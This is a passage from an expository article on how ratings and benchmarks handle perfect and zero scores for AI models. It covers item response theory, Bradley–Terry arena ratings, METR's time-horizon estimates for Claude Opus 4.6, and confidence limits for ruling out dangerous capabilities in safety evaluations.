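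Clipping also ignores the length of the test. A model that solves 30 problems out of 30 and one that solves 1,319 out of 1,319 both enter the fit with 0.999, whereas EPR puts them 806 and 1,464 points above their items because it starts from the number of successes rather than the percentage. On GSM8K, a model with one error scores 99.92%, which clipping also lowers to 0.999, so the fit treats it the same as a model with no errors. The noise level that the fit learns for each benchmark may partly reflect its length, because scores on short tests are more scattered, but it can't restore the difference between those two models.

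Epoch AI also limits the effect of extreme scores by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after rescaling for guessing and known errors. A model that got everything right on every benchmark would have no index value, which seems better than a value that came mostly from the clipping limit. Models that qualify keep their extreme scores. Rescaling can turn an ordinary-looking raw score into a perfect one. For example, a raw score of 57% on the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 counts as 100%.

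### Items that everyone passes or fails

Items can have extreme scores too, like the 188 AutoformBench tasks that every model solved or every model failed. Maximum likelihood estimates an item's difficulty as minus infinity if every model solves it and infinity if every model fails it.

Winsteps removes both kinds of extreme result, perfect or zero scorers and items that everyone passed or failed, while it estimates the rest. Afterwards it puts them back with adjusted scores. Linacre points out that removing some of them can make others extreme, so the program may have to repeat the process until nothing is left. This small table of results would have that effect:

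| | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | right | right | right |
| Middling model | right | right | wrong |
| Weak model | right | wrong | wrong |

The program first removes the strong model, which got everything right, and the easy item, which everyone solved. Neither of the two remaining models solved the hard item, and the weak model solved neither remaining item, so the program removes the hard item and the weak model too. The middling model now has a perfect score on the one item left. The table ranks the models and items as clearly as any results could, but maximum likelihood can't estimate a finite distance between any two of them.

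Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which all their models got the same result, because such items can't help compare those models. But an item that all current models fail may be what evaluators need to test the next one. In Hofmann and colleagues' method, the items that none of their 102 models solved all have effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model better than all 102 would reach these items quickly, and the method couldn't tell which of these items are harder, so the researchers recommend refitting it regularly with newer models.

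Whole benchmarks raise the same issue. Ho and colleagues say they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest ones, and attribute this to scores near the flat bottom of the curve. With a slope of 1, a model's expected score is 1.8% on a benchmark 4 logits above its ability and 0.25% on one 6 logits above. The two difficulties are 347 Elo points apart, but the scores differ by less than two percentage points. The flatness of the curve explains why the difficulty estimates are so uncertain better than it explains why they would be too high. Errors in the answer key are a more direct reason for overestimates, since they lower every good model's score and make a benchmark look harder than it is.

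### One ability or several?

An IRT score with a single ability assumes that the stronger of two models has the better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that this can be far from true. They analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Some differences had nothing to do with reasoning, such as certain models doing better when the correct option was A and others when it was C. For one pair whose totals differed by 14 answers, removing the estimated effect of such preferences moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

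Ho and colleagues accept that capability can't be reduced to one number. They used a single scale to find out whether the simplest approach would work, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores it explained 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

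Hofmann and colleagues tested the objection by fitting item response models with one to five abilities. Within a single benchmark, those with more than one ability didn't fit consistently better. But when they fitted one ability to all six benchmarks together, the score became less valid. For example, the language model Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, as its falling accuracy on TruthfulQA shows, yet its estimated ability rose. The researchers therefore kept one ability per benchmark, which is a sensible compromise when each benchmark tests one kind of skill.

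Estimating several abilities separately doesn't solve the problem of perfect scores, and may produce more of them. A model that misses one of 100 items has a finite estimate of overall ability. If the items measure four abilities, with 25 items each, the same model has perfect scores on three of them, and a prior or some other rule must determine those three estimates.

### Too few test-takers

Exam designers often have results from thousands of people, but AI evaluators often have only tens or hundreds of models, and far more items than models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) warn in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that item difficulties estimated from so few test-takers can be much less precise. Testing the same model again reduces the noise in its own results but does not add an independent test-taker.

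Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked them in the second. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors on the item parameters, and 68% with them. On HarmBench, the priors raised the figure from 38% to 76%. Unlike a prior on the ability of one perfect scorer, these priors can be tested against other data.

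Takayama and Shimizu propose collecting more information from each answer to a multiple-choice question. Some language models report the probability they assign to each option, and the researchers use the probability of the correct option instead of marking the answer right or wrong. In their simulations, adding test-takers with such probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number with right-or-wrong answers.

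Their method could also separate some models with perfect scores. Suppose two models each choose the correct option on all 20 items, but one gives it a probability of 0.99 every time and the other 0.7. Counting those probabilities as partial credit gives totals of 19.8 and 14 out of 20, which correspond to ratings 798 and 147 Elo points above the items. Both ratings are finite without a prior, and the gap between them comes from the models' answers.

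However, the probabilities measure a model's confidence, which may not match how often it would be right on new questions. They are also unavailable for many of the strongest models, because the developer doesn't release them or because the model reasons at length before it answers, so no single probability describes its choice.

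## Do head-to-head ratings between models avoid it?

Head-to-head ratings make extreme scores rarer, but a model that wins every comparison still has no finite rating. The best-known ratings of this kind come from arenas such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. An arena has no hardest item, so it can keep measuring progress after models have solved the hardest items on a benchmark. A new model that beats the current leader 64% of the time is rated 100 points higher, and its successor can be rated higher still.

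### Rating everyone at once

Most arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. Each player i has a positive strength πᵢ and beats player j with probability

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A player of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. The model gives the same curve as Elo, because 400 · log10(π) converts a strength π into Elo points. Unlike a performance rating, a Bradley–Terry fit doesn't require the opponents' ratings in advance. It estimates all the players' strengths together, as the values that make the whole table of results most probable. With those strengths, each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number.

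Head-to-head ratings have the same problem. Newman (2022) points out in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* that maximum likelihood gives an undefeated player infinite strength and a player who loses every game a strength of zero.

Software can hide this. Zermelo's method starts with a guess and improves it in rounds, and for an undefeated player with n wins against opponents of strength 1, each round replaces π with

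n / (n/(π + 1)) = π + 1.

If the player starts at strength 1, the rating is 802 points above the opponents after 100 rounds and 1,200 points above after 1,000. The number of wins cancels out, so the rating depends only on when the program stops. Newman's own method reaches infinity in a single round, which makes the problem obvious.

### Ford's condition

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that all the ratings are finite exactly when, for every way of splitting the players into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. An undefeated model breaks this condition because, if we put it alone in one group, the other group has no wins against it.

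The condition can also fail when every model has lost some games. Suppose several new models sometimes beat one another but always beat the old ones. The fit can then rate the models within each group relative to each other, but the gap between the two groups is infinite. A single win by an old model over a new one would make the gap finite.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows how to find which win probabilities the results determine, using chains of wins such as A beating B and B beating C. If chains run both ways between two players, the estimated chance that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, the player at the start of the chain has an estimated chance of 1. If there is no chain, as with two undefeated models that have never met, any probability fits the results equally well.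 An evaluator could publish the partial order that these chains define and give numbers only where the results determine them.

Arenas seldom face the problem because they collect many votes and voters' preferences vary. A model would need a lead of about 1,245 points over average opponents to have an even chance of winning 900 independent comparisons in a row. The risk is greatest for a new model with few votes, or for one much better than the rest of the pool. Stronger opponents will eventually arrive, but the newest leader can still have the problem until they do.

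### Five wins in five

The usual remedies combine the results with a penalty or a prior. A ridge penalty subtracts λ times the sum of the squared ratings from the log-likelihood, with ratings measured in logits from the average, so a large rating has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Firth's bias reduction uses the Jeffreys prior, which also produces the half-count correction. Newman assumes that before any games, a player's chance of beating the average player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving each player one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against the average player.

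Newman's prior is equivalent to adding what Glickman calls a phantom player, with one win and one loss. Glickman's other method, pseudo-games, instead adds fractional wins between the real players.

In Glickman's example, player A beats player B in five straight games. Adding half a win to each side gives A 5.5 wins and B 0.5, so the odds are 11 to 1 and A leads by 417 points. Under Newman's prior, A's strength is 3 and B's is 1/3. We can check this by adding A's expected wins, 4.5 in the five games against B and 1.5 in the two against the phantom player. The total is six, which matches A's five real wins and one fictitious one.

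The table gives the result for several rules.

| What the analyst adds | A's lead in Elo points | A's chance of winning the next game |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom player, 40 wins and 40 losses for each player | 39 | 56% |
| Pseudo-games, 1.26 wins for each player | 279 | 83% |
| Newman's prior | 382 | 90% |
| Firth's bias reduction (half a win for each player) | 417 | 92% |
| CPR, with B's rating known in advance | 500 | 95% |
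| Ridge penalty with λ = 0.01 | 810 | 99.1% |
| Pseudo-games, 1/98 of a win for each player | 1,076 | 99.8% |
| Nothing | infinite | 100% |

Firth's half-win for each side amounts to an imaginary draw between A and B. CPR also adds an imaginary draw, but its imaginary opponent's rating rises along with A's. That draw would therefore not keep A's rating finite in a Bradley–Terry fit, which counts each game separately.

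Glickman chose the values of 40 and 1.26 by cross-validation in his analysis of the 2025 baseball season. They give nearly the same ratings for baseball but very different ones for the two players here. With 30 teams, adding 1.26 wins per pair gives each team about 36.5 extra wins and as many extra losses, close to the phantom player's 40. With two players there is only one pair, so each player gets only 1.26 extra wins and as many extra losses. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a setting that works for one pool suits another.

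*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) fits arena-style ratings with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.01. This penalty can have little effect on nearly every model on a leaderboard but still determine the top model's rating. For a model that wins 540 of 900 comparisons with average opponents, it changes the rating by less than a hundredth of a point. If the model wins all 900, the penalty determines the rating, which is about 1,488 points above average. Raising λ to 0.1 would lower it to about 1,135.

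### Which remedy predicts best?

Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, tested three of these methods on simulated tournaments with 20, 40 or 60 players. They fitted ratings to the early rounds and used them to predict the rest, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. Their measure of accuracy heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. They compared the methods with a naive forecast that always gave the first-named player a 58% chance of winning.

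With 20 players and few games, maximum likelihood did worse than the naive forecast. Firth's method did considerably better in most settings, but it could also do worse than the naive forecast when games were few and the players' strengths varied widely. The ridge penalty was the most accurate throughout. Varin and Firth drew the players' true strengths from a bell curve, which is what a ridge penalty assumes, but the results hardly changed when they used a distribution with more exceptional players.

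Varin and Firth estimated their penalty from pairs of games that share a player. If players who win one game usually win their others too, strengths must vary widely, so the penalty should be weak. This method uses results from the whole pool, which are a better basis for the penalty than one undefeated player's results. Still, when each player has few games, they suggest adding two imaginary pairs of results per player before estimating the penalty.

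Glickman's baseball example is less informative about extreme scores, because every team won and lost many games. Adding the tuned phantom player lowers the estimated chance that Milwaukee, the strongest team, beats Colorado, the weakest, from 80% to 71%. Glickman uses predictions to tune each method but doesn't report which predicts best, and Newman tests only speed.

All this is a good reason to prefer a tuned penalty to plain maximum likelihood. It is weaker support for any particular rating of an undefeated AI model, because a penalty that predicts well across a pool may still be wrong for a model unlike the others.

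### Chess engines as fixed opponents

In Kolasani and colleagues' test, LLM CHESS, models play a chess engine whose skill levels have known ratings, so a model's rating doesn't depend on which other models take part. The researchers calculate the rating by maximum likelihood without a prior, and their program searches only from 400 points below the weakest opponent a model has faced to 400 points above the strongest. A model that plays a single level must therefore score between 9.1% and 90.9% for the search to find its rating. At its low setting, o3-mini scored 10.6% against the weakest level, just above the minimum.

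Models that lose every game get no rating. Kolasani and colleagues list 35 models that scored 0% against the random player, and all their losses came from invalid actions or endless dialogue. The researchers also did not rate o3 at its medium setting, which beat the random player every time. On the later *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which combines games against the engine and the random player, the Elo column is also blank for a model that has won or lost every game.

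A blank rating is more informative than an arbitrary number, and for a strong model it should be temporary. Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* reported in a September 2025 update that recent models such as GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com. The highest of the engine's 25 levels is rated 3,250 by the project's formula, well above these models. But a model that beat that level every time would again have no rating.

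A weaker opponent would not help at the bottom, where models lose because of invalid actions. Evaluators would have to change the format of the test.

### Turning benchmark items into games

Evaluators can also turn an ordinary benchmark into head-to-head games. On each item, a model that answers correctly beats one that answers incorrectly, and they tie if both are right or both are wrong.

This has a real advantage under the Rasch model. Suppose models A and B have abilities θ_A and θ_B. On any item that exactly one of them solves, the odds that it was A are

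e^(θ_A − θ_B).

The item's difficulty has cancelled out, so we can compare the two models without estimating it. If A alone solved 30 items and B alone solved 10, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's lead is 191 points. The lead is the same whether both models solved another 50 items or another 5,000.

But a model with a perfect score never loses such a game, so if we ignore ties, its rating is infinite. Two models with perfect scores have no decisive games against each other, so the results can't rank one above the other. This would happen to the 22 models that made no errors on SingleEq.

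Counting a tie as half a win for each side makes the ratings finite, but items that both models pass then pull their ratings together. On SingleEq, each perfect model would have one win and 99 ties against GPT-4o mini, which made one error. That is a score of 50.5 out of 100, which gives a lead of only 3.5 Elo points. Adding 900 easy questions that both models solved would shrink the lead to 0.35 points. If ties are ignored instead, those questions contribute nothing to the ratings.

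The conversion also makes the evidence look larger than it is. The 24 models tested on SingleEq gave 2,400 answers, which become 27,600 games when every model plays every other on every item. These games aren't independent, because each answer appears in 23 of them.

Even the original answers may not be independent. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built the 6,690 industrial maintenance questions in *DiagnosticIQ* from only 118 expert rules, and they estimate an effective sample size of about 130. The top three of the 29 language models they tested scored within one point of one another, and tests that allowed for the shared rules could not separate them. Turning the questions into thousands of games would not add the evidence needed to rank these models.

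### What an arena rating measures

Where people vote on answers, a rating measures how often they prefer one model's answers to another's, so Kargi and Salinas describe their target as a model's rating on the human leaderboard, not an underlying skill. The result depends on who votes. When Kargi and Salinas compared eight AI judges with human voters on 55 models, the judges mostly put the models in a similar order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. But the judges exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak models, which led to average errors of 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points.

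Kargi and Salinas reduced the average error to 17.9 points by replacing each win or loss with an estimated probability based on how far apart the judge had scored the two answers. This can also keep an undefeated model's rating finite. If a model wins all five of its games and each win is replaced with a 90% probability, it scores 4.5 out of five and leads by 382 rating points, without any imaginary games. Its rating then depends on the judge's scores and on how the analyst converts them into probabilities.

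A finite rating can still be a poor summary of the results. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that the model fails when preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time, Ford's condition holds and all three get the same rating. The predicted chance of winning is therefore 50% in every pairing, when the actual rate is 90% for one side.

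A high rating also doesn't mean that a model can do any particular task. When two models both fail to solve a problem, a voter may still prefer the clearer of the wrong answers, and when both solve it, the vote may depend on style or length. An arena can therefore separate models that all score zero or all score perfectly on a benchmark, but possibly for reasons unrelated to what the benchmark measures. Only differences between ratings matter, so the ratings would not change if every model improved by the same amount on the Elo scale. A 200-point lead means that voters are expected to prefer the higher-rated model's answers about 76% of the time, whether both models' answers are usually right or usually wrong.

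## What happened when a published capability measure ran out of hard tasks?

Arenas get new opponents whenever developers release new models, but a fixed set of tasks eventually has too few that are hard for the best models. This happened in early 2026 to the time horizon, a widely followed measure that expresses AI ability in hours of human work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do, publishes the measure. Its estimate for the leading model became very imprecise while that model was still failing some of the tasks, well before perfect scores became a problem.

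### Measuring ability in hours

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes.

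To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where h is the horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that each slope belongs to a model instead of an item. METR gets the difficulties from human times, so it doesn't have to estimate them from the AI models' own results. The same fit gives the task length for any other success rate p:

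h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

If a model's 50% horizon is h and its slope is β, its 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. If all models share the same slope, METR's results imply that it is about 0.84. At that slope, doubling the length of a task has about the same effect on a model's chances as making a chess opponent 100 Elo points stronger has on a player's.

METR's early-2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a human from about a second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

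As on other benchmarks, repeated attempts at the same task add little information. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure is 83%. The precision of a horizon therefore depends mainly on the number of different tasks near the model's limit.

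### When the midpoint leaves the data

Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The curve through these two points crosses 50% at one hour, which is the model's horizon. If the success rate on the four-hour tasks were five percentage points higher or lower, the horizon would change only slightly, to 70 or 51 minutes.

A stronger model might solve 95% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its curve wouldn't reach 50% until 51 hours, far beyond the longest task. Raising the success rate on eight-hour tasks by the same five points would now move the horizon to 158 hours, and lowering it by five would move the horizon to 28 hours. The model's ability on eight-hour tasks is no harder to describe than before, but its horizon depends on extending the curve to task lengths at which nobody has tested it.

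If a model solved every task, its horizon would be infinite. If it solved every task up to four hours long and failed every longer one, the best-fitting slope would be infinite, and any horizon between four hours and the next task length would fit equally well.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much closer to the second example than the first. METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for it on February 20, 2026, and lowered the figure to about 12 hours in March after correcting a mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite and more than 12 times the lower limit, a difference of about 370 Elo points at the common slope.

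Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor's interval starts at almost the same value, so the interval alone gives little idea of how much the models had improved.

The raw results were easier to interpret than the 12-hour horizon estimate. The suite had 19 tasks that METR thought would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, four of them reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. But Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and these results were enough to show that the forecast was much too low.

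Ismail's ratings would not have helped here because Opus 4.6 had failed some tasks. EPR would therefore equal the ordinary estimate, and CPR's imaginary draw would make little difference among 228 tasks. A benchmark can stop providing evidence about a model's upper limit before the model reaches a perfect score.

### A penalty left in by mistake

Until March 3, 2026, METR unintentionally subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when it fitted each curve. The penalty acted on the slope, β, rather than on ability, and it pushed the horizons of the strongest and weakest models further apart.

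To see why, suppose a strong model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its horizon is nine hours. If a penalty lowers the slope to 0.9 but leaves the success rate at one hour unchanged, the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it reaches 50% at 11.5 hours instead of nine. For a weak model that solves 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2.

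Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. The top model, Opus 4.6, lost about 17%, or more than two hours, although its answers had not changed. Models in the middle of the suite were hardly affected.

The penalty would not have produced a finite horizon for a perfect score either, because it limited only the slope. Raising h without limit would still have moved the predicted probability of success on every task toward 1.

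### A better record and a lower horizon

METR then checked how much the results depended on the shape of the curve. In one test it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

This happened because Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which the logistic curve predicts should almost never happen. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% divides the probability of the results by 1,000, compared with 10 for a failure at a predicted 90%. A shallower curve fits these failures better because it predicts less success on easy tasks, but it also predicts more success on very long ones. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon instead almost doubled, to more than two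 hours.

An ordinary performance rating can't fall when a loss becomes a win, because its slope is fixed and a higher score requires a higher rating. METR's method could give a lower time horizon for better results because it estimated a separate slope for each model, and the longest tasks were too few and too short to constrain that slope.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches certainty more slowly, minimized squared errors, or averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. Across these methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most other models' horizons varied less.

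Near a ceiling, the 80% horizon has the advantage of lying within the range of the tasks. In the example of the strong model above, changing the success rate on eight-hour tasks by five points moves it only between about six and 15 hours. But in METR's comparison, it is more sensitive than the 50% horizon to the choice of curve, so it may not be the safer choice.

METR compared the curves by cross-validation, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The method that predicted best used a single slope for all models. METR had started by pulling each model's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until the slopes were all the same. Based on METR's figures, this method puts Opus 4.6 at about eight hours and 20 minutes.

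Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result in October 2026 with data on 26 models. The common slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time improved the predictions further. Tasks between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. For the strongest models, however, the resulting curves nearly match the common-slope curve. The better statistics helped most in the middle of the suite, where there was plenty of evidence.

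Using a common slope for all models is a good solution to part of the problem, because models that fail more often provide information about the slope. Researchers can use other models' results to test whether this improves predictions. But it assumes that the strongest model's success rate falls with task length in the same way as the other models' rates, and METR had no results on tasks longer than 30 hours to check this.

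### Fewer tasks, and uncertain lengths

The choice of tasks mattered at least as much as the choice of curve. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR used only the private tasks, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The estimates for most other models changed by 5% to 10%.

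METR attributes nearly all of the difference to RE-Bench. On one of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did, and on three others the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to at least 86%. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this kind of optimization problem, but a few such tasks should not raise its result on a general scale by almost five hours. Contamination could also explain such a gap, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones.

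The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if measurement error inflated its time.

METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. For leading models, it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

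The table collects the estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| With the mistaken penalty | about 14 h 30 min |
| Standard fit, penalty removed | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard fit, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
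| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All seven values fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the interval accurately reflected the uncertainty, which the single figure of 12 hours did not show. Most of the alternatives give lower estimates, but other corrections raise them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

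The trend over time is more reliable than the individual horizons. In the same analysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but none of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But errors that affect only the longest tasks could make the growth rate wrong as well. For instance, if METR recruited better engineers for the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short.

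### If a model had solved every task

We can also use METR's suite to illustrate a finite rating, in hours, for a perfect score. Suppose a model solved all 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and each took a human 12 hours. For simplicity, we can count one attempt per task, treat the tasks as independent and leave out the shorter ones.

With the common slope and Ismail's usual threshold of 0.75, the model's EPR would correspond to a horizon of about 1,770 hours, or 44 working weeks. A threshold of 0.5 would give about 610 hours, and the 95% lower confidence limit would be about 100 hours. The slope matters more than the threshold. With the shallower slope that METR fitted to Opus 4.6 alone, a threshold of 0.75 would give more than 13,000 hours, or over six years of full-time work.

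None of these figures is a reasonable forecast of how the model would do on a project lasting several months, because nothing in the suite resembles one. The increase from 12 hours to 1,770 is about 720 Elo points, which looks much like the bonuses for perfect scores in chess. How much the formula adds to the results is easier to see in hours.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that are harder to mark

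METR had already released an expanded task suite in January 2026 to stay ahead of the models, because most tasks in the original took humans eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called even the expanded suite "now nearly saturated". In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that the chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

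METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the chart that month, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8. When it added Mythos Preview, METR noted that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Mythos Preview was the last model on the original chart. METR later listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon, and it generally attributes such gaps to its limited capacity.

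The notice was a better response than a new formula would have been. A result of "above 16 hours" still places a model ahead of every model whose shorter horizon METR could measure well. It can't rank two models above the limit, but this suite provided little basis for ranking them anyway.

Writing longer tasks is not enough to extend the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human completion time beyond 30 hours as it does for shorter tasks. If difficulty leveled off again, as it does between two and 30 minutes, a small improvement could move a model's horizon from days to weeks.

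Cotra raises a more basic doubt, which is that a month of work may be no harder for an AI system than many shorter tasks plus the job of coordinating them, because people can divide most projects that last months into smaller pieces. METR already counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they are easy to split up. A software project is harder to classify, since much of the difficulty may lie in deciding how to divide it. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, instead of how long one person would need.

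On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results for public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. No model could have demonstrated this ability on the old suite, because all of its tasks were shorter than a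 working week.

Models also scored zero on an open-ended task. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Unlike the old suite, tasks like these leave plenty of room for improvement, but marking them takes expert judgment.

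## Which number should a safety decision rest on?

Most safety decisions need a limit on a model's ability, and a single best estimate can mislead. Showing that a model has reached a dangerous capability requires a lower limit, and ruling that capability out requires an upper limit. A perfect score gives only a lower limit, and a zero gives only an upper limit. EPR and CPR turn both results into finite numbers, so readers can't tell from the rating that a limit is missing.

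Ranking two models requires comparing them on the items where their results differ. Suppose model A solves all 30 items on a test and model B solves 29. EPR rates A about 221 points higher, but if the models are equally able, either was equally likely to be the one that missed an item, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. For 95% confidence, A would have to solve at least five items that B fails and fail none that B solves, because equally able models would split five such items entirely in A's favour only about 3% of the time.

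A wrong ranking may do little harm, but wrongly ruling out a dangerous capability could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. Enough verified successes can establish this, however many other attempts fail. OpenAI had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 models below Critical, reporting that they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on their own in testing. The lower rating relies on failed attempts, so its strength depends on how many attempts the testers made and how hard they tried to make the models succeed.

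### Thirty failures in a row

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The exact 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 95% upper limit on p is 9.5% after 30 failures and 0.99% after 300. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/n. This shortcut, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives 10% for 30 failures and 1% for 300. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

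After a perfect score, the same formula limits the failure rate.

A model with a 9.5% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Thirty failures in testing therefore can't rule out that the model would very probably succeed at least once for an attacker who also makes 30 attempts. Ruling out lower success rates takes many more attempts, especially if one of them succeeds.

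| Success rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Attempts needed if all fail | Attempts needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, the 95% limits on the success rate are about 0.1% and 2.1%. At the observed rate, a tester who stopped after 30 attempts would have had an 82% chance of seeing no successes. The tester could then have accurately reported that the model never succeeded, even though it was capable of producing these exploits.

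For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". To turn a statement like this into an upper limit, a reader needs to know how many attempts it is based on and what they involved.

### When the limit is too low

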